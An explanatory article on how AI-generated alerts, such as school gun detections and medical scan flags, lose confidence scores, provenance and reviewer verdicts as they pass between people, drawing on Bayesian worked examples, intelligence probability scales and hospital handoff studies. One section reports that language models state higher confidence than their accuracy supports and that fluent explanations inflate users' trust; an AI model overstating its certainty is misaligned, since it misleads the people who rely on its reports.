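# How AI alerts lose their confidence levels, sources and reviewer verdicts as they pass between people

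## The path of an AI alert and what should travel with it

An AI alert is a message, started by an AI system, that something may need action, such as a possible gun on a school camera or a possible tumour on a scan. In October 2025, armed police in Baltimore County, Maryland, handcuffed and searched a high-school student over such an alert, although school safety staff had already reviewed and cancelled it (Tsui and Sottile, *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*, CNN).

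An alert, or flag, often passes through several people and pieces of software before anyone acts on it. Each may shorten it, reword it or forward only part of it. The last person may then receive only the words "possible gun", with no way to tell whether a trained reviewer has confirmed the machine's guess, rejected it or not checked it.

### From detector to responder

Most alert systems fit a chain of five roles. The *detector* is the AI system together with the rule that decides when it sends an alert. A *first reviewer* looks at the evidence and records a *verdict*: confirmed, dismissed or undecided. A *relay*, which can be a dispatcher or a program that sends text messages, passes the alert on without judging it. A *decision-maker* has the authority to choose what happens next, and a *responder* carries out that choice. A *handoff* occurs whenever information or responsibility passes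 from one person or team to the next. A *downstream actor* is anyone who receives the alert after others have handled it and who may act on it.

One person can fill several of these roles. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital case in which a tool marks suspect regions on a head scan and attaches a probability of bleeding. The radiologist or emergency doctor who reviews the mark may also decide on the treatment. In school security, more people share the work. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) describes the procedure for Omnilert, the software that searches the district's camera images for guns. Omnilert generates the alert, and trained staff in the district's safety department either cancel it or validate it and notify the county police. Other administrators receive the alerts and cancellations,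 but only for awareness.

That last arrangement adds a branch to the chain, where people can receive an alert before any verdict exists. What they believe afterwards depends on whether they have received and read a second message.

### Four things to keep attached

The first item is confidence, some measure of how likely the alert is to be true. Detectors usually attach a *confidence score* to each detection, but this number may not equal the chance that the detection is right.

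*Provenance* is the record of where an alert came from, on what evidence, when, and who has handled it. For a camera alert, that means the camera, the time, the detector's version and, most importantly, the clip itself. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) deals with flags on suspicious numbers in databases that software has compiled from scientific papers. When the paper, page, table cell and original snippet are attached, a reviewer needs only seconds per check. A blurred video frame takes more judgement than a number in a table, but someone who later receives the alert without any frame can only decide whether to trust the sender.

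Verdicts should travel with the reviewer's name and the evidence the reviewer saw. A *dismissal* is a verdict that an alert is false or needs no action, and a *cancellation* is the message that announces it. A dismissal can sit in a database for an hour without the cancellation reaching anyone. "Undecided" should also be a separate status. The procedure in *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* holds a flagged number, with a stated reason, when nobody can settle whether it is wrong, so that readers don't mistake an open question for a settled one.

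Finally, the alert should carry its current status and the time that status was current. A verdict is one person's judgement at one moment, and the status is where the alert stands after all the verdicts so far. A second reviewer may overturn the first, so a message that was accurate at 10:00 can be wrong by 10:05. A text message does not update itself, so the reader needs the time to see that it may be out of date.

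Attaching this information to an alert does not guarantee that anyone uses it. Gaube and colleagues count valid confidence estimates among the cues that human overseers need, and argue that monitoring suffers when cues are hidden, late or scattered across systems. They also distinguish between having a cue, noticing it and interpreting it correctly. Their framework came from an expert seminar, so it does not measure how serious each failure is. A worked example gives a rough sense of the scale.

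### A worked example: one phrase, three probabilities

A hypothetical network of school cameras records 100,000 events, 10 of which show a gun. The *base rate*, the share of all cases examined that contain the thing looked for, is 0.01%. The detector catches 9 of the 10 guns. It also raises about 100 false alerts among the 99,990 harmless events, an error rate of only 0.1%. Of the roughly 109 alerts, 9 are true, so the *positive predictive value*, the share of alerts that are true, is about 8%.

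Now a reviewer checks every alert, rejecting 95% of the false ones and, by mistake, 5% of the true ones. Twenty such networks, combined to keep the counts in whole numbers, would have 2,000,000 events, 200 guns, and, before review, 180 true alerts and 2,000 false ones.

| What has happened to the alert | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has reviewed it | 180 | 2,000 | about 8% |
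| A reviewer has dismissed it | 9 | 1,900 | about 0.5% |
| A reviewer has confirmed it | 171 | 100 | about 63% |

An alert from any row can reach a police officer as "possible gun". An officer who mistakes a dismissed alert for a confirmed one overestimates the chance of a gun by a factor of more than 100.

The reason is easier to see in odds. Before the review, the odds that an alert is true are 9 to 100. The reviewer confirms 95% of true alerts but only 5% of false ones, so a confirmation multiplies the odds by 19, to 171 to 100. A dismissal divides the original odds by 19, to 9 to 1,900. The odds after a confirmation are therefore 361 times the odds after a dismissal, and the recipient can't tell which apply if the relay leaves out the one word that gives the verdict.

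Either verdict can be wrong. Of the 271 confirmed alerts, 100 are false, and a dismissed alert is still about 47 times as likely to involve a gun as a camera event picked at random. The reviewer's error rates also need to be measured on alerts like these, because someone who rejects 95% of harmless images in a training exercise may reject a smaller share of the harmless images that fooled a detector. The share of true alerts among the confirmed ones would then be lower.

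The 8% depends on the place as much as on the machine. Write *b* for the base rate, *c* for the share of real guns that the detector catches and *f* for the share of harmless events that set it off. Bayes' theorem then gives

positive predictive value = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

With *b* at 0.0001, *c* at 0.9 and *f* at 0.001, the result is the 8% above. In a place where 1,000 events in 100,000 show a gun, about 90% of the same, unchanged detector's alerts are true.

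Published test results can mislead for this reason. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (Dumitru and Spînu, 2026) reports a weapon detector with 94.3% precision, also called positive predictive value. But 1,747 of the 2,191 test images showed a weapon. A far smaller share of images from a school corridor would show one, so 94.3% is not the chance that an alert from a corridor is true.

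*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 11 teams built software to find early cancerous changes in endoscopy images of the gullet. About 12% of the images in the test set showed such changes. When the best system was set to catch 90% of those images, 32% of its alerts were true. The organisers then resampled the set so that one image showed such changes for every 100 that did not, which is closer to what a doctor sees in routine checks. At the same 90% catch rate, 3.5% of the best system's alerts were true.

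Baltimore County's record with Omnilert seems to fit the same pattern. The Baltimore Banner, citing an investigation by Maryland's inspector general for education, reported that the system had sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023 and that fewer than 1% of them had required a call to the police. The positive predictive value could be higher than that, since an alert about an officer's own gun would be correct but require no call. Still, the figure suggests that the 8% in the example is, if anything, too high.

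### What a cut-off discards

A detector of this kind computes a score, and its operators or makers choose a threshold above which the score becomes an alert. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) writes this step as a function that equals 1 when the score exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise, where the threshold depends on how harmful false alarms are relative to misses. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both become 1.

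If 20 of the 109 alerts from the first network scored above 0.9, and those 20 included 8 of the 9 real guns, an alert in that group would be true 40% of the time. The other 89 alerts, scoring between 0.5 and 0.9, would include one real gun, so about 1% of them would be true. Someone who received only "possible gun", without the score, couldn't tell the two groups apart and would have to treat every alert as having an 8% chance of being true.

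Later recipients cannot work out a missing score from a bare "yes". Any rule they apply has to treat an alert scored 0.51 and one scored 0.99 alike, because the two messages are identical. A police force with time to check 20 of the 109 alerts would find between one and two guns, on average, if it picked at random, but eight if it used the scores. The recipient therefore needs either the score (or a grade based on it) or fresh evidence, such as the clip, a second camera or a call to somebody in the building.

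Test results from the fire and smoke module in Dumitru and Spînu's system give some idea of how much fresh evidence helps. On single images, extra filters for confidence, size and colour cut false alarms from 19.4% to 8.9% of harmless images, but they also cut detection from 89.7% to 53.6% of the images that showed fire or smoke. On video, the full module also waits until a detection has persisted over several frames. False alarms fell from 13 of 25 harmless clips to 1, and the module still caught 23 of the 24 real cases. The clips were few and came from a different collection than the images, so the two results are not exactly comparable. The direction still makes sense, because further frames hold information that the first one lacked, whereas stricter filtering of one frame mostly reduces false alarms by missing more real cases.

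A bare "yes" also doesn't show how high the cut-off was. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, ran two publicly available detectors on the same 4,306 images. At a cut-off of 0.5, one detector missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke and the other missed 8.4%. To hold misses to 5%, the first needed a cut-off of about 0.28 and the second about 0.42. A control room that receives alerts from both would have no reason to suspect this difference, which is a good reason to include the detector's name and cut-off in an alert's provenance.

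A reviewer's verdict also works as a cut-off, because it doesn't record how sure the reviewer was. One reviewer may be nearly certain that the object is a phone while another hesitates over a blurred frame, but both press the same "dismiss" button. An "undecided" option or a short note preserves some of that information.

Missed objects are a separate problem because they leave nothing to pass on. The tenth gun in the example produced no alert, so no reviewer could reconsider it. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out that an object the detector misses has no confidence score. Lowering the cut-off does not always help either. In some of the missed fire and smoke images that Sandireddy examined, the detector had marked nothing, even at a score of 0.001. For downstream actors, the absence of an alert is therefore weak evidence of safety, and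 good handling of alerts cannot make it stronger.

### Why a score of 0.9 is not a 90% chance

Forwarding scores is useful only if people know how to read them, and "90%" is easy to misread. The detector in the example catches 90% of guns, but only 8% of its alerts are true. Readers can't tell from either figure what a score of 0.90 beside an image means.

The natural reading, a 90% chance of a gun, is right only when the detector has good *calibration*, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often its predictions turn out true. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), which deals with detectors that move from one setting to another, gives the example that about 80% of predictions with a score of 0.8 should be correct. It adds that this agreement often breaks down after a move. Scores may then be too high or too low, and the error can differ between kinds of object.

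A change in the base rate is enough to cause the breakdown. Suppose a developer has calibrated a detector perfectly on a collection in which half the images show a gun. A score of 0.9 there means the odds of a gun are 9 to 1. Since the odds were even before looking, the evidence in such an image is 9 times as likely to come from a gun as from something harmless. If the detector is then used where 1 event in 10,000 shows a gun, the starting odds are 1 to 9,999. The same evidence multiplies those odds by 9, so the chance of a gun is about 0.09%. Even the 8% in the worked example requires much stronger evidence, about 900 times as likely to come from a gun as from anything else. The detector would have given that evidence a score of about 0.999 on the developer's collection.

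Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured the effect on 30 medical image tasks. They calibrated their networks on one mix of cases, tested them on increasingly lopsided mixes, and found that the scores generally drifted further from the true frequencies as the mixes diverged. Their most lopsided mix was only ten to one, far milder than the imbalance in searching school camera footage for guns. A simple correction using an estimate of the new base rate kept the error close to zero, even when the estimate was slightly off. The correction assumes that images of each kind look the same in both places, and a new camera or different lighting can make that assumption false. Few researchers seem to recalibrate. Of 53 papers that used the same data, Godau and colleagues found one that explicitly mentioned doing so.

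An uncalibrated score can still be good enough for deciding which alerts a person should look at first, but it is a poor basis for telling a police officer that a gun is 90% likely. In *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026), the AI grader's scores were much closer to the official human scores on answers it had marked with high confidence than on the others. On one assessment, though, 87 of the 1,724 answers with high confidence and no request for review, about 5%, were still off by more than one point.

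An organisation can give officers a number to take at face value only if it knows how often its alerts turn out to be true at its own site, and it cannot learn that from the alerts alone. In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) examined an unusual case in which outsiders could check this rate. They ran one detector, which looks for sudden price moves, over three sets of dates on which an official economic announcement might have come out, and compared its detections with the official calendar. None of the detections was false on the first set, 9% were on the second, and 82% were on the third. The first result was guaranteed, because every date in that set had an announcement. Anyone who had averaged the first two results would have expected about 95% of the detections in the third set to be real, but only 18% were. Without the calendar, a user could not have told which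 detections were false. A school district's nearest equivalent to that calendar is a record of what was really in front of the camera at each alert, kept for dismissed alerts as well as confirmed ones.

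## Putting confidence into words: lessons from intelligence analysis

A school district that keeps such a record might learn that 63% of its confirmed alerts are true. The dispatcher who calls the police will still probably say "likely gun" or "possible gun" instead of "63%", and the officer has to estimate the probability from that word. If the dispatcher and officer attach different numbers to the word, neither will notice, because both think they understand it.

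US intelligence analysts ran into this problem in 1951. Like the dispatcher, they send uncertain judgements to people who must act on them and can't easily inspect the evidence. Their usual remedy is *estimative language*, a fixed list of probability words that each stand for a numerical range.

### Kent's "serious possibility"

In March 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that produced it, recalled in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him a few days after the estimate what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was taken aback, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked his fellow board members what odds they had had in mind when they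 approved the wording. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20, a 16-fold difference in odds.

Kent and Maxwell Foster, a lawyer on the board, set out to match words to odds. They first assigned numbers to 11 phrases, but intelligence evidence was too rough to support such fine distinctions. They started again from the numbers and settled on five levels: "almost certain" (93%, give or take about 6 percentage points), "probable" (75%, give or take 12), "chances about even" (50%, give or take 10), "probably not" (30%, give or take 10) and "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take 5).

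Kent left "possible" off the scale. He wanted analysts to use it only for things that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds nobody could estimate, and never to strengthen it with "serious" or "distinct". By that rule, "possible gun" would mean that nobody had estimated the odds of a gun. Ordinary readers don't follow the rule. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) notes that in older studies some people took "possible" to mean a chance near zero and others a chance near 50%.

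Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", objected that fixed definitions gave language a bogus precision. They also argued that many readers are poets too and will miss the meaning of a carefully chosen word, which Kent conceded with regret. A survey printed alongside his essay, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, gave some support to both sides. Wark found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" but much disagreement about other expressions. According to a later introduction to Kent's essay, his efforts to quantify such judgements did not prevail.

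The essay also describes an early attempt to keep a warning attached to the figures it qualified. Kent's office once had to produce tables showing how a foreign country might divide a future stock of nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. The accompanying text explained that the figures rested on assumptions. In case somebody separated the two, the analysts overprinted the tables in red with an instruction not to use them without the full caution. The equivalent for a camera alert would be to print "not yet reviewed" on the image itself, so that anyone who forwards only the image also forwards the label.

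### The seven steps of Directive 203

US intelligence agencies now have an official list of terms for expressing likelihood. It is part of Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees these agencies. Analysts who state a likelihood must use one of the directive's two sets of terms.

| Probability | First set | Second set |
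|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

The directive strongly discourages mixing the two sets. A reader who sees "likely" in one paragraph and "probable" in the next may look for a difference the analyst didn't intend. Analysts who mix them must add a disclaimer saying that the terms mean the same probability.

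The directive has changed since 2015, but its scale, its rule on mixing and its rules on confidence still match ODNI's original text. The US Intelligence Community website gives June 2023 as the date of the latest revision and approval. The current copy has two technical amendments, one about the official who handles analysts' complaints and one that requires annual training.

The list suits forecasts about wars and elections better than alerts about rare events. In the school camera example, a confirmed alert (63%) would be "likely" and an unreviewed one (8%) "very unlikely". A dismissed alert (0.5%) would be below the lowest range on the scale. An 8% chance of a gun in a school is a good reason to look at the camera, yet "very unlikely" sounds like advice to ignore it. Kent worried about the same effect at higher probabilities. He argued that a 30% chance of something important matters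 a great deal, but that a reader who sees "improbable" will probably take a more negative view than the writer meant.

### Likelihood and confidence

Directive 203 also distinguishes likelihood from confidence, which people confuse in everyday speech. *Likelihood* is the chance that an event happens or that a claim is true. The directive uses *confidence* to mean how well founded the judgement is, given the logic, the amount and quality of the evidence, and the analyst's grasp of the subject. It bars analysts from putting a confidence level, such as "high confidence", and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

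Suppose two camera alerts each have a 60% chance of being true. The first estimate rests on a clear clip and three years of local records, and the second on a blurred frame from a camera installed last week. The second estimate could change a lot after another look, so the recipient has more reason to ask for one. A detector's confidence score doesn't show how strong the evidence behind an estimate is, since the new camera may attach a score of 0.95 to its blurred frame.

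A 2019 study, which ODNI released in 2024, traces the long period of confusion that led to the rule. The October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes was among those that used confidence levels without explaining them, and it also relied on a source who had invented his account. Congress responded in 2004 with a law requiring analysts to express uncertainty or confidence properly. The first version of Directive 203, in 2007, required analysts to state their confidence but did not define the levels. Most agencies settled on high, moderate and low, but they disagreed about the criteria. All stressed the quality of the sources, while some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception.

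Senior readers complained about sentences that contained both a likelihood and a confidence level, and the 2015 text kept the two apart. ODNI's study found that the confusion continued. Many products seemed to default to "moderate", and a label that rarely changes gives the reader little information. Likelihood and confidence are also not fully independent. In the study's invented example, an analyst judges with low confidence that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow. The study calls this combination nonsensical because near-certainty needs strong evidence. It sets out four options: improve the guidance, rebuild the concept, replace it or do nothing.

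Someone passing on an alert can avoid much of this by giving the reason for the confidence level instead of the level itself. "One blurred frame, no second camera" takes about as long to say as "low confidence", and an officer can understand it without a definition.

### How readers interpret the directive's words

In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested how people read the terms of Directive 203. They recruited 924 members of the public, just over half of them in Australia, and showed each person eight sentences from US intelligence reports. "Very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely" each appeared twice. For each sentence, participants gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the writer meant.

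The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four versions. The first showed only the words, the second added a link to the directive's table, the third showed a word's range when the reader hovered over it, and the fourth gave the range in brackets after the word, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

Wintle and colleagues scored agreement by dividing the overlap between a reader's range and the official one by the full span the two ranges cover together. If someone read "very unlikely" as 1–15%, against the official 5–20%, the two ranges shared 10 points out of a span of 19, for a score of 53%. Average overlap was 66% when the official range appeared in brackets beside the words, compared with 32% for the words alone. These percentages measure how closely the ranges matched, not how many readers understood the words correctly.

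The score also penalises readers who give narrow ranges. A person who takes "likely" to mean 60–75% is entirely within the official 55–80% but scores only 60%. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, therefore re-analysed the data, measuring the share of each reader's range that fell inside the official one. Agreement rose in every case but was still much higher with brackets.

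| What readers saw | Overlap, Wintle and colleagues | Overlap, Mandel and Irwin | Best estimates inside the official range, Wintle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Range on hovering | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% | 82% |

The link and the hover text did poorly partly because many people ignored them. Only 47% of those with a link opened the table, and 46% of those with hover text reported using it. If many people taking a survey about the meaning of words don't look them up, a police officer on the way to a school is even less likely to.

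Brackets leave several problems unsolved. Even when the text included the numbers, readers put 18% of their best estimates outside the official range. "Unlikely" had the worst agreement of the four terms, which is a problem for alerts about rare events, most of which can only be described honestly with a low-probability term. Mandel and Irwin point out that brackets can also mislead readers in a new way. In "likely [55–80%]", the numbers define the word, but a reader may take them for the analyst's own range for this event. The analyst might believe 75–85%, which straddles "likely" and "very likely". Participants also only had to interpret a sentence, not act on it or pass it on.

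### Different lists for the same words

A list of probability terms helps only when sender and reader use the same one. Mandel and Irwin note that the United Kingdom and NATO also tie words to numbers, but with different terms and ranges from the US. One Canadian intelligence unit used tenths, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate research for governments, uses open-ended ranges, so "likely" covers everything above 66%, including what it calls "very likely".

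| Term | Kent, 1964 | Directive 203 | Climate panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | 95–99% | not listed |
| Very likely | not listed | 80–95% | over 90% |
| Likely | 63–87% | 55–80% | over 66% |
| Unlikely | 20–40% | 20–45% | under 33% |
| Very unlikely | not listed | 5–20% | under 10% |

A US analyst may correctly call a 15% chance "very unlikely", but a reader trained on the climate panel's list would just as correctly take the phrase to mean less than 10%.

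The meaning of "possible" varies even more. In Kent's day, photo-interpreters called a reading of an image "possible" when it was reasonable and more likely than the alternatives they had considered, which Kent equated with his own "probable". Military attachés graded reports on a six-point code in which 2 meant "probably true" and 3 "possibly true". *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security* (2021), a work on how organisations share security information, compares several such scales and matches "possibly true" to 55–80%. A "possible gun" could therefore mean a better-than-even chance to someone trained on that code and almost nothing to a member of the public.

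### What happens when people pass the word on

Under Directive 203, an analyst who puts the probability of an event at 56% and one who puts it at 79% both write "likely". The odds are about 1.3 to 1 for the first analyst and 3.8 to 1 for the second, a threefold difference that later readers cannot recover from the word.

Each reader then decides what probability the word means. In the experiment by Wintle and colleagues, the average best estimate for "likely" was 73%, with a standard deviation of 13 points. An average reader would therefore take the 56% judgement to be 17 points higher than it was, and the 79% judgement to be 6 points lower. If the estimates follow a bell curve, about three in ten readers would settle on 80% or more. One of those readers might call the event "very likely" in a new report, which would move the original 56% up a category without any new evidence. A doctor's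 hedge could drift in the same way at a shift change.

The small number of terms explains only part of this loss. If all probabilities from 1% to 99% were equally common and everyone read each term as the middle of its range, using Directive 203's seven terms would produce an average error of just under 5 points. The spread among actual readers is much larger, at 13 points for "likely" and about 21 for "unlikely". A longer list of terms would do little to reduce that spread. Copying the sender's exact word helps more, because the extra error arises when people convert the word to a number in their heads and then choose a new word. Copying the original number avoids converting between words and numbers.

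Software can also convert between numbers and words. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 language models to turn a number between 0 and 100 into a probability word and then, in a separate query, to turn that word back into a number. On average, GPT-5.5 got within 4.5 points of the original number and Claude Haiku 4.5 within 15. Four smaller models missed by more than 26 points, which is worse than always answering 50, which would miss by 25. A relay that uses a small model to word its messages could therefore lose nearly all the information in the original number.

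The larger models were fairly consistent with themselves, but models generally attached higher numbers to the words than people did in the studies used for comparison. The biggest gap was at "possible", which averaged about 51% for the models and 37% for people. So a human reader will tend to take a model's chosen word to mean a lower probability than the model would attach to it. Some of the gap may come from changes in usage, since most of those studies are decades old.

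### The case for sending the number

The simplest way to avoid these errors is to send "56%". The recipient can compare it with the figure in another report or set a rule for acting on it, and someone can later check how often events given that figure happened. Mandel and Irwin describe another experiment, with 1,202 people and NATO's list, in which numerical ranges produced significantly better agreement than words alone, with or without the words beside them. They suggest dropping the words, so that the range can only be the analyst's own estimate.

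Numbers may also improve decisions. In an experiment reported in *Words or Numbers?* (2025), participants read five probability phrases from climate reports, and individual readings of each phrase varied by about 12 points. Even people who inferred the intended probability correctly made less optimistic and less rational choices when it was given in words rather than numbers. The choice of words can also sway readers for or against an option. Wintle and colleagues cite an older study in which almost three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment with "some possibility" of working as one whose effectiveness was "quite uncertain", although a control group had given the two phrases the same probability.

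The oldest objection to numerical probabilities is false precision. "63%" looks like a measurement, but an analyst arrives at it by judgement when assessing a foreign government. Yet people can make finer distinctions than their vocabulary suggests. Wintle and colleagues cite research in which forecasters of political events could usefully distinguish nine to twelve levels of probability, while people asked to name probabilities tend to produce only five or six terms. Giving a range such as "50–70%" also answers much of the objection.

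How strongly the objection applies to alerts depends on where the number comes from. A district that can say "171 of our last 271 confirmed alerts were true" is reporting a count, so the precision isn't false. A raw detector score has no such count behind it, and sending it without the label "detector score, not a probability" could do more harm than sending "unconfirmed".

The other obstacle has been analysts' reluctance. Kent suspected that writers liked vague phrases partly because they avoided responsibility for the estimate by using them. Some evidence suggests that the reluctance fades. Wintle and colleagues recount an eight-year trial, from 2004 to 2011, in which the head of a Canadian intelligence unit had analysts put numbers beside their words. Staff resisted at first, especially percentages, which they feared would look scientific. The unit head later reported that people had grown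 used to the numbers and that the practice drew more attention to the judgements. His account covers only his own unit and has no comparison group, so it is evidence that the practice can last for years, but not that it improved decisions.

### When a language model states its own confidence

Language models can express their confidence in hedges and percentages, but these may not match how often the models are right. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. The gap grew on harder questions, where a warning would be most useful.

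Readers often get no such warning. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people estimated the chance that a model's answer was correct from its explanation alone. They overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations raised their trust even when the answers were no better. They judged more accurately when the wording was matched to the probability the model had internally assigned to its answer. The study used older models, such as GPT-3.5, but a fluent message can still sound more certain than the evidence justifies.

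*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) suggests that the source of the hedge matters. Its 210 participants read messages about whether a puzzle piece had been placed correctly, in tasks where only 36% of the pieces had been. With a generic message, people rated the chance of success at 78 out of 100 on average, with almost no difference between right and wrong placements. Hedged messages lowered the average to 56 and opened a gap of 28 points between right and wrong placements. Showing people the board worked about as well, with a gap of 27 points. Hedges that the model wrote itself lowered the average almost as much, to 62, but the gap was only 9 points, so people became more doubtful without getting much better at telling right placements from wrong ones. Only 42 people saw that version, so the exact figure is uncertain, but for an alert the result favours sending the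 image over the model's assessment of its own reliability.

Labels and percentages also have problems. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 US adults a chatbot's answer, sometimes with a high or low confidence label or a figure of 85% or 30%. These indicators slightly affected how accurate participants thought the answer was, but the effect on their trust disappeared once they learned whether the answer was correct.

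Interviews with eight users, also by Warren and colleagues, help explain why such indicators are hard to interpret. Some users took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the cited source, and several switched between meanings during one conversation. One woman took "very confident" to mean that the system had already double-checked its answer, so she didn't need to. An officer who read "high confidence" that way would treat an alert nobody had reviewed as confirmed. Eight interviews can't show how common that reading is, but adding a separate line, "human review: none," would rule it out.

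## What patient handoffs lose

A line such as "human review: none" can help a police officer only if the dispatcher passes it on. Some of the best evidence on how often people relay such details comes from hospitals. Doctors there hand over the same patients at every shift change, so researchers can compare what one doctor said with what the next one knew.

### Five handoffs in a row

*An experimental comparison of handover methods* (Bhabra, Mackeith and colleagues, 2007) measured how much information survives a series of handoffs. Junior doctors in Britain passed on 12 fictional patients, with 20 facts each, from one doctor to the next five times in a row. They used three methods: talking only, talking while the receiver took notes, and using a printed sheet that contained all the facts.

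| Method | Facts left after five handoffs | Average share kept at each handoff |
|---|---|---|
| Speech only | 2.5% | 48% |
| Speech and notes | 85.5% | 97% |
| Printed sheet | 99% | 99.8% |

When doctors handed off patients by speech alone, 33% of the facts remained after the first handoff. After the fifth, the last doctor knew an average of half a fact per patient. Doctors lost the largest share of facts in the first handoff and about half of what was left in each later one, probably because a shorter list is easier to remember.

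The doctors lost important facts as often as minor ones. Similarly, a busy dispatcher relaying an alert from memory may be as likely to forget that a reviewer rejected it as to forget the camera number.

The experiment involved only five doctors in a quiet room, and nobody in a real hospital would try to recite 240 facts from memory. A dispatcher may have only five or six facts to pass on, so the 2.5% figure does not predict the result for gun alerts. The ranking of the methods is more likely to hold elsewhere, because writing helps wherever memory is unreliable.

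Bhabra and colleagues add that the printed sheet works only if someone keeps it up to date. Copying information onto a sheet or into a text message keeps people from forgetting it, but the copy doesn't change when the information becomes wrong.

### Senders overestimate what they conveyed

*Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication* (Chang, Arora and colleagues, 2010) found that senders often don't notice these losses, so they don't know to repeat the missing facts. The researchers interviewed interns (doctors in their first year of training) at a children's hospital in Chicago. They asked the outgoing intern to predict what the incoming one would name as the important information about each patient, then asked the incoming intern to name it.

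The 52 interviews covered 72 patients. In 60% of cases, the outgoing intern had not successfully communicated the most important piece of information, despite believing they had. The two interns also disagreed about the reasons for 60% of the items, such as why a patient was taking a particular drug. Both interns still rated their handoffs highly.

The handoff conditions were better than in many hospitals. According to UChicago Medicine's *Communication often fumbled during patient hand-offs in hospital* (2010), the interns had a separate room, 10 to 15 minutes and supervision by more experienced doctors. They could also look at the written handoff notes during the interviews. Handoff notes can therefore preserve nearly every fact without showing the reader which one matters most.

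In some of the 60%, the incoming interns may have heard the information but not considered it important enough to mention. That can be just as harmful as never hearing it. For example, an officer may hear "school staff have looked at it" and not realise that they rejected the alert.

The interns successfully communicated 65% of tasks and 69% of advice about what might happen next, but only 38% of plain facts. A plain fact like "the reviewer rejected this alert" might get through more reliably with an instruction attached, such as "don't send officers unless a second camera shows a gun". This is an extrapolation, because Chang and colleagues compared different pieces of information, not different wordings of the same one.

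### How doubt disappears

Doctors can leave out their doubts before the first handoff, when they write down a diagnosis. In *The diagnostic certainty levels of junior clinicians*, Chen, Nagendran and colleagues (2021) examined 850 admission records from one month at the Royal London Hospital, all written by doctors below the rank of consultant, the most senior grade in Britain. The doctors gave a single diagnosis in 420 records and expressed no uncertainty in 309 of those (74%).

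Some of these entries needed no hedge. Of the 420, 67 named only a symptom or sign, such as chest pain, and 16 named only a laboratory result. Even if all 83 lacked a hedge, doctors would still have left one out of 226 of the other 337 entries, or about two-thirds.

No doctor described a diagnosis as "definite" or "confirmed" either. An entry that just said "pneumonia" could have come from a doctor who was sure, had doubts or hadn't considered how sure they were. Many of the cases may have been simple. Chen and colleagues could not compare the entries with the diagnoses at discharge, so the error rate among diagnoses written without a confidence level is unknown.

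Doctors who listed several diagnoses expressed some uncertainty in 80% of 430 records. Naming an alternative itself shows doubt, and it is harder to overlook than an adjective such as "probable". Chen and colleagues note that the staff who turn British medical records into standard codes may accept "probable" but not "likely" or "query". Two doctors with the same doubt could therefore be recorded differently in the hospital's data because they chose different words.

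Speakers often express doubt in small words that are easy to miss. In *Implicit expression of uncertainty* (2020), Gärtner, Berberat and colleagues analysed how German medical students handed over simulated patients. The students said that something was "maybe" an abscess, or that a patient was stable "at the moment". Some combined certainty and doubt in one phrase, as in "of course one could maybe order" a test. The researchers write that trainees hide their doubts because correct answers earn good grades and many doctors regard uncertainty as a weakness.

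In *Frequency of medical students' language expressing implicit uncertainty in simulated handovers* (2022), Gärtner, Prediger and colleagues counted the expressions that 87 final-year students used to weaken or strengthen statements in 261 simulated handoffs. They found 1,879 that weakened a statement and 1,505 that strengthened one, or about 13 per handoff in total. Of the weakening expressions, 618 were words like "maybe" or "presumably", which convey doubt without giving a reason. Another 301 pointed to something missing, such as a test result that had not come back.

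The hedges seem informative. Students used the fewest, 192 and 219, for the two patients whose illnesses they most often identified correctly. They used 434 for an angry man with severe stomach pain that was hard to explain. But they also used more strengthening words for him, 323 compared with 163 and 193 for the two easier patients. A listener who judged by those words alone could easily think the students were more certain about him.

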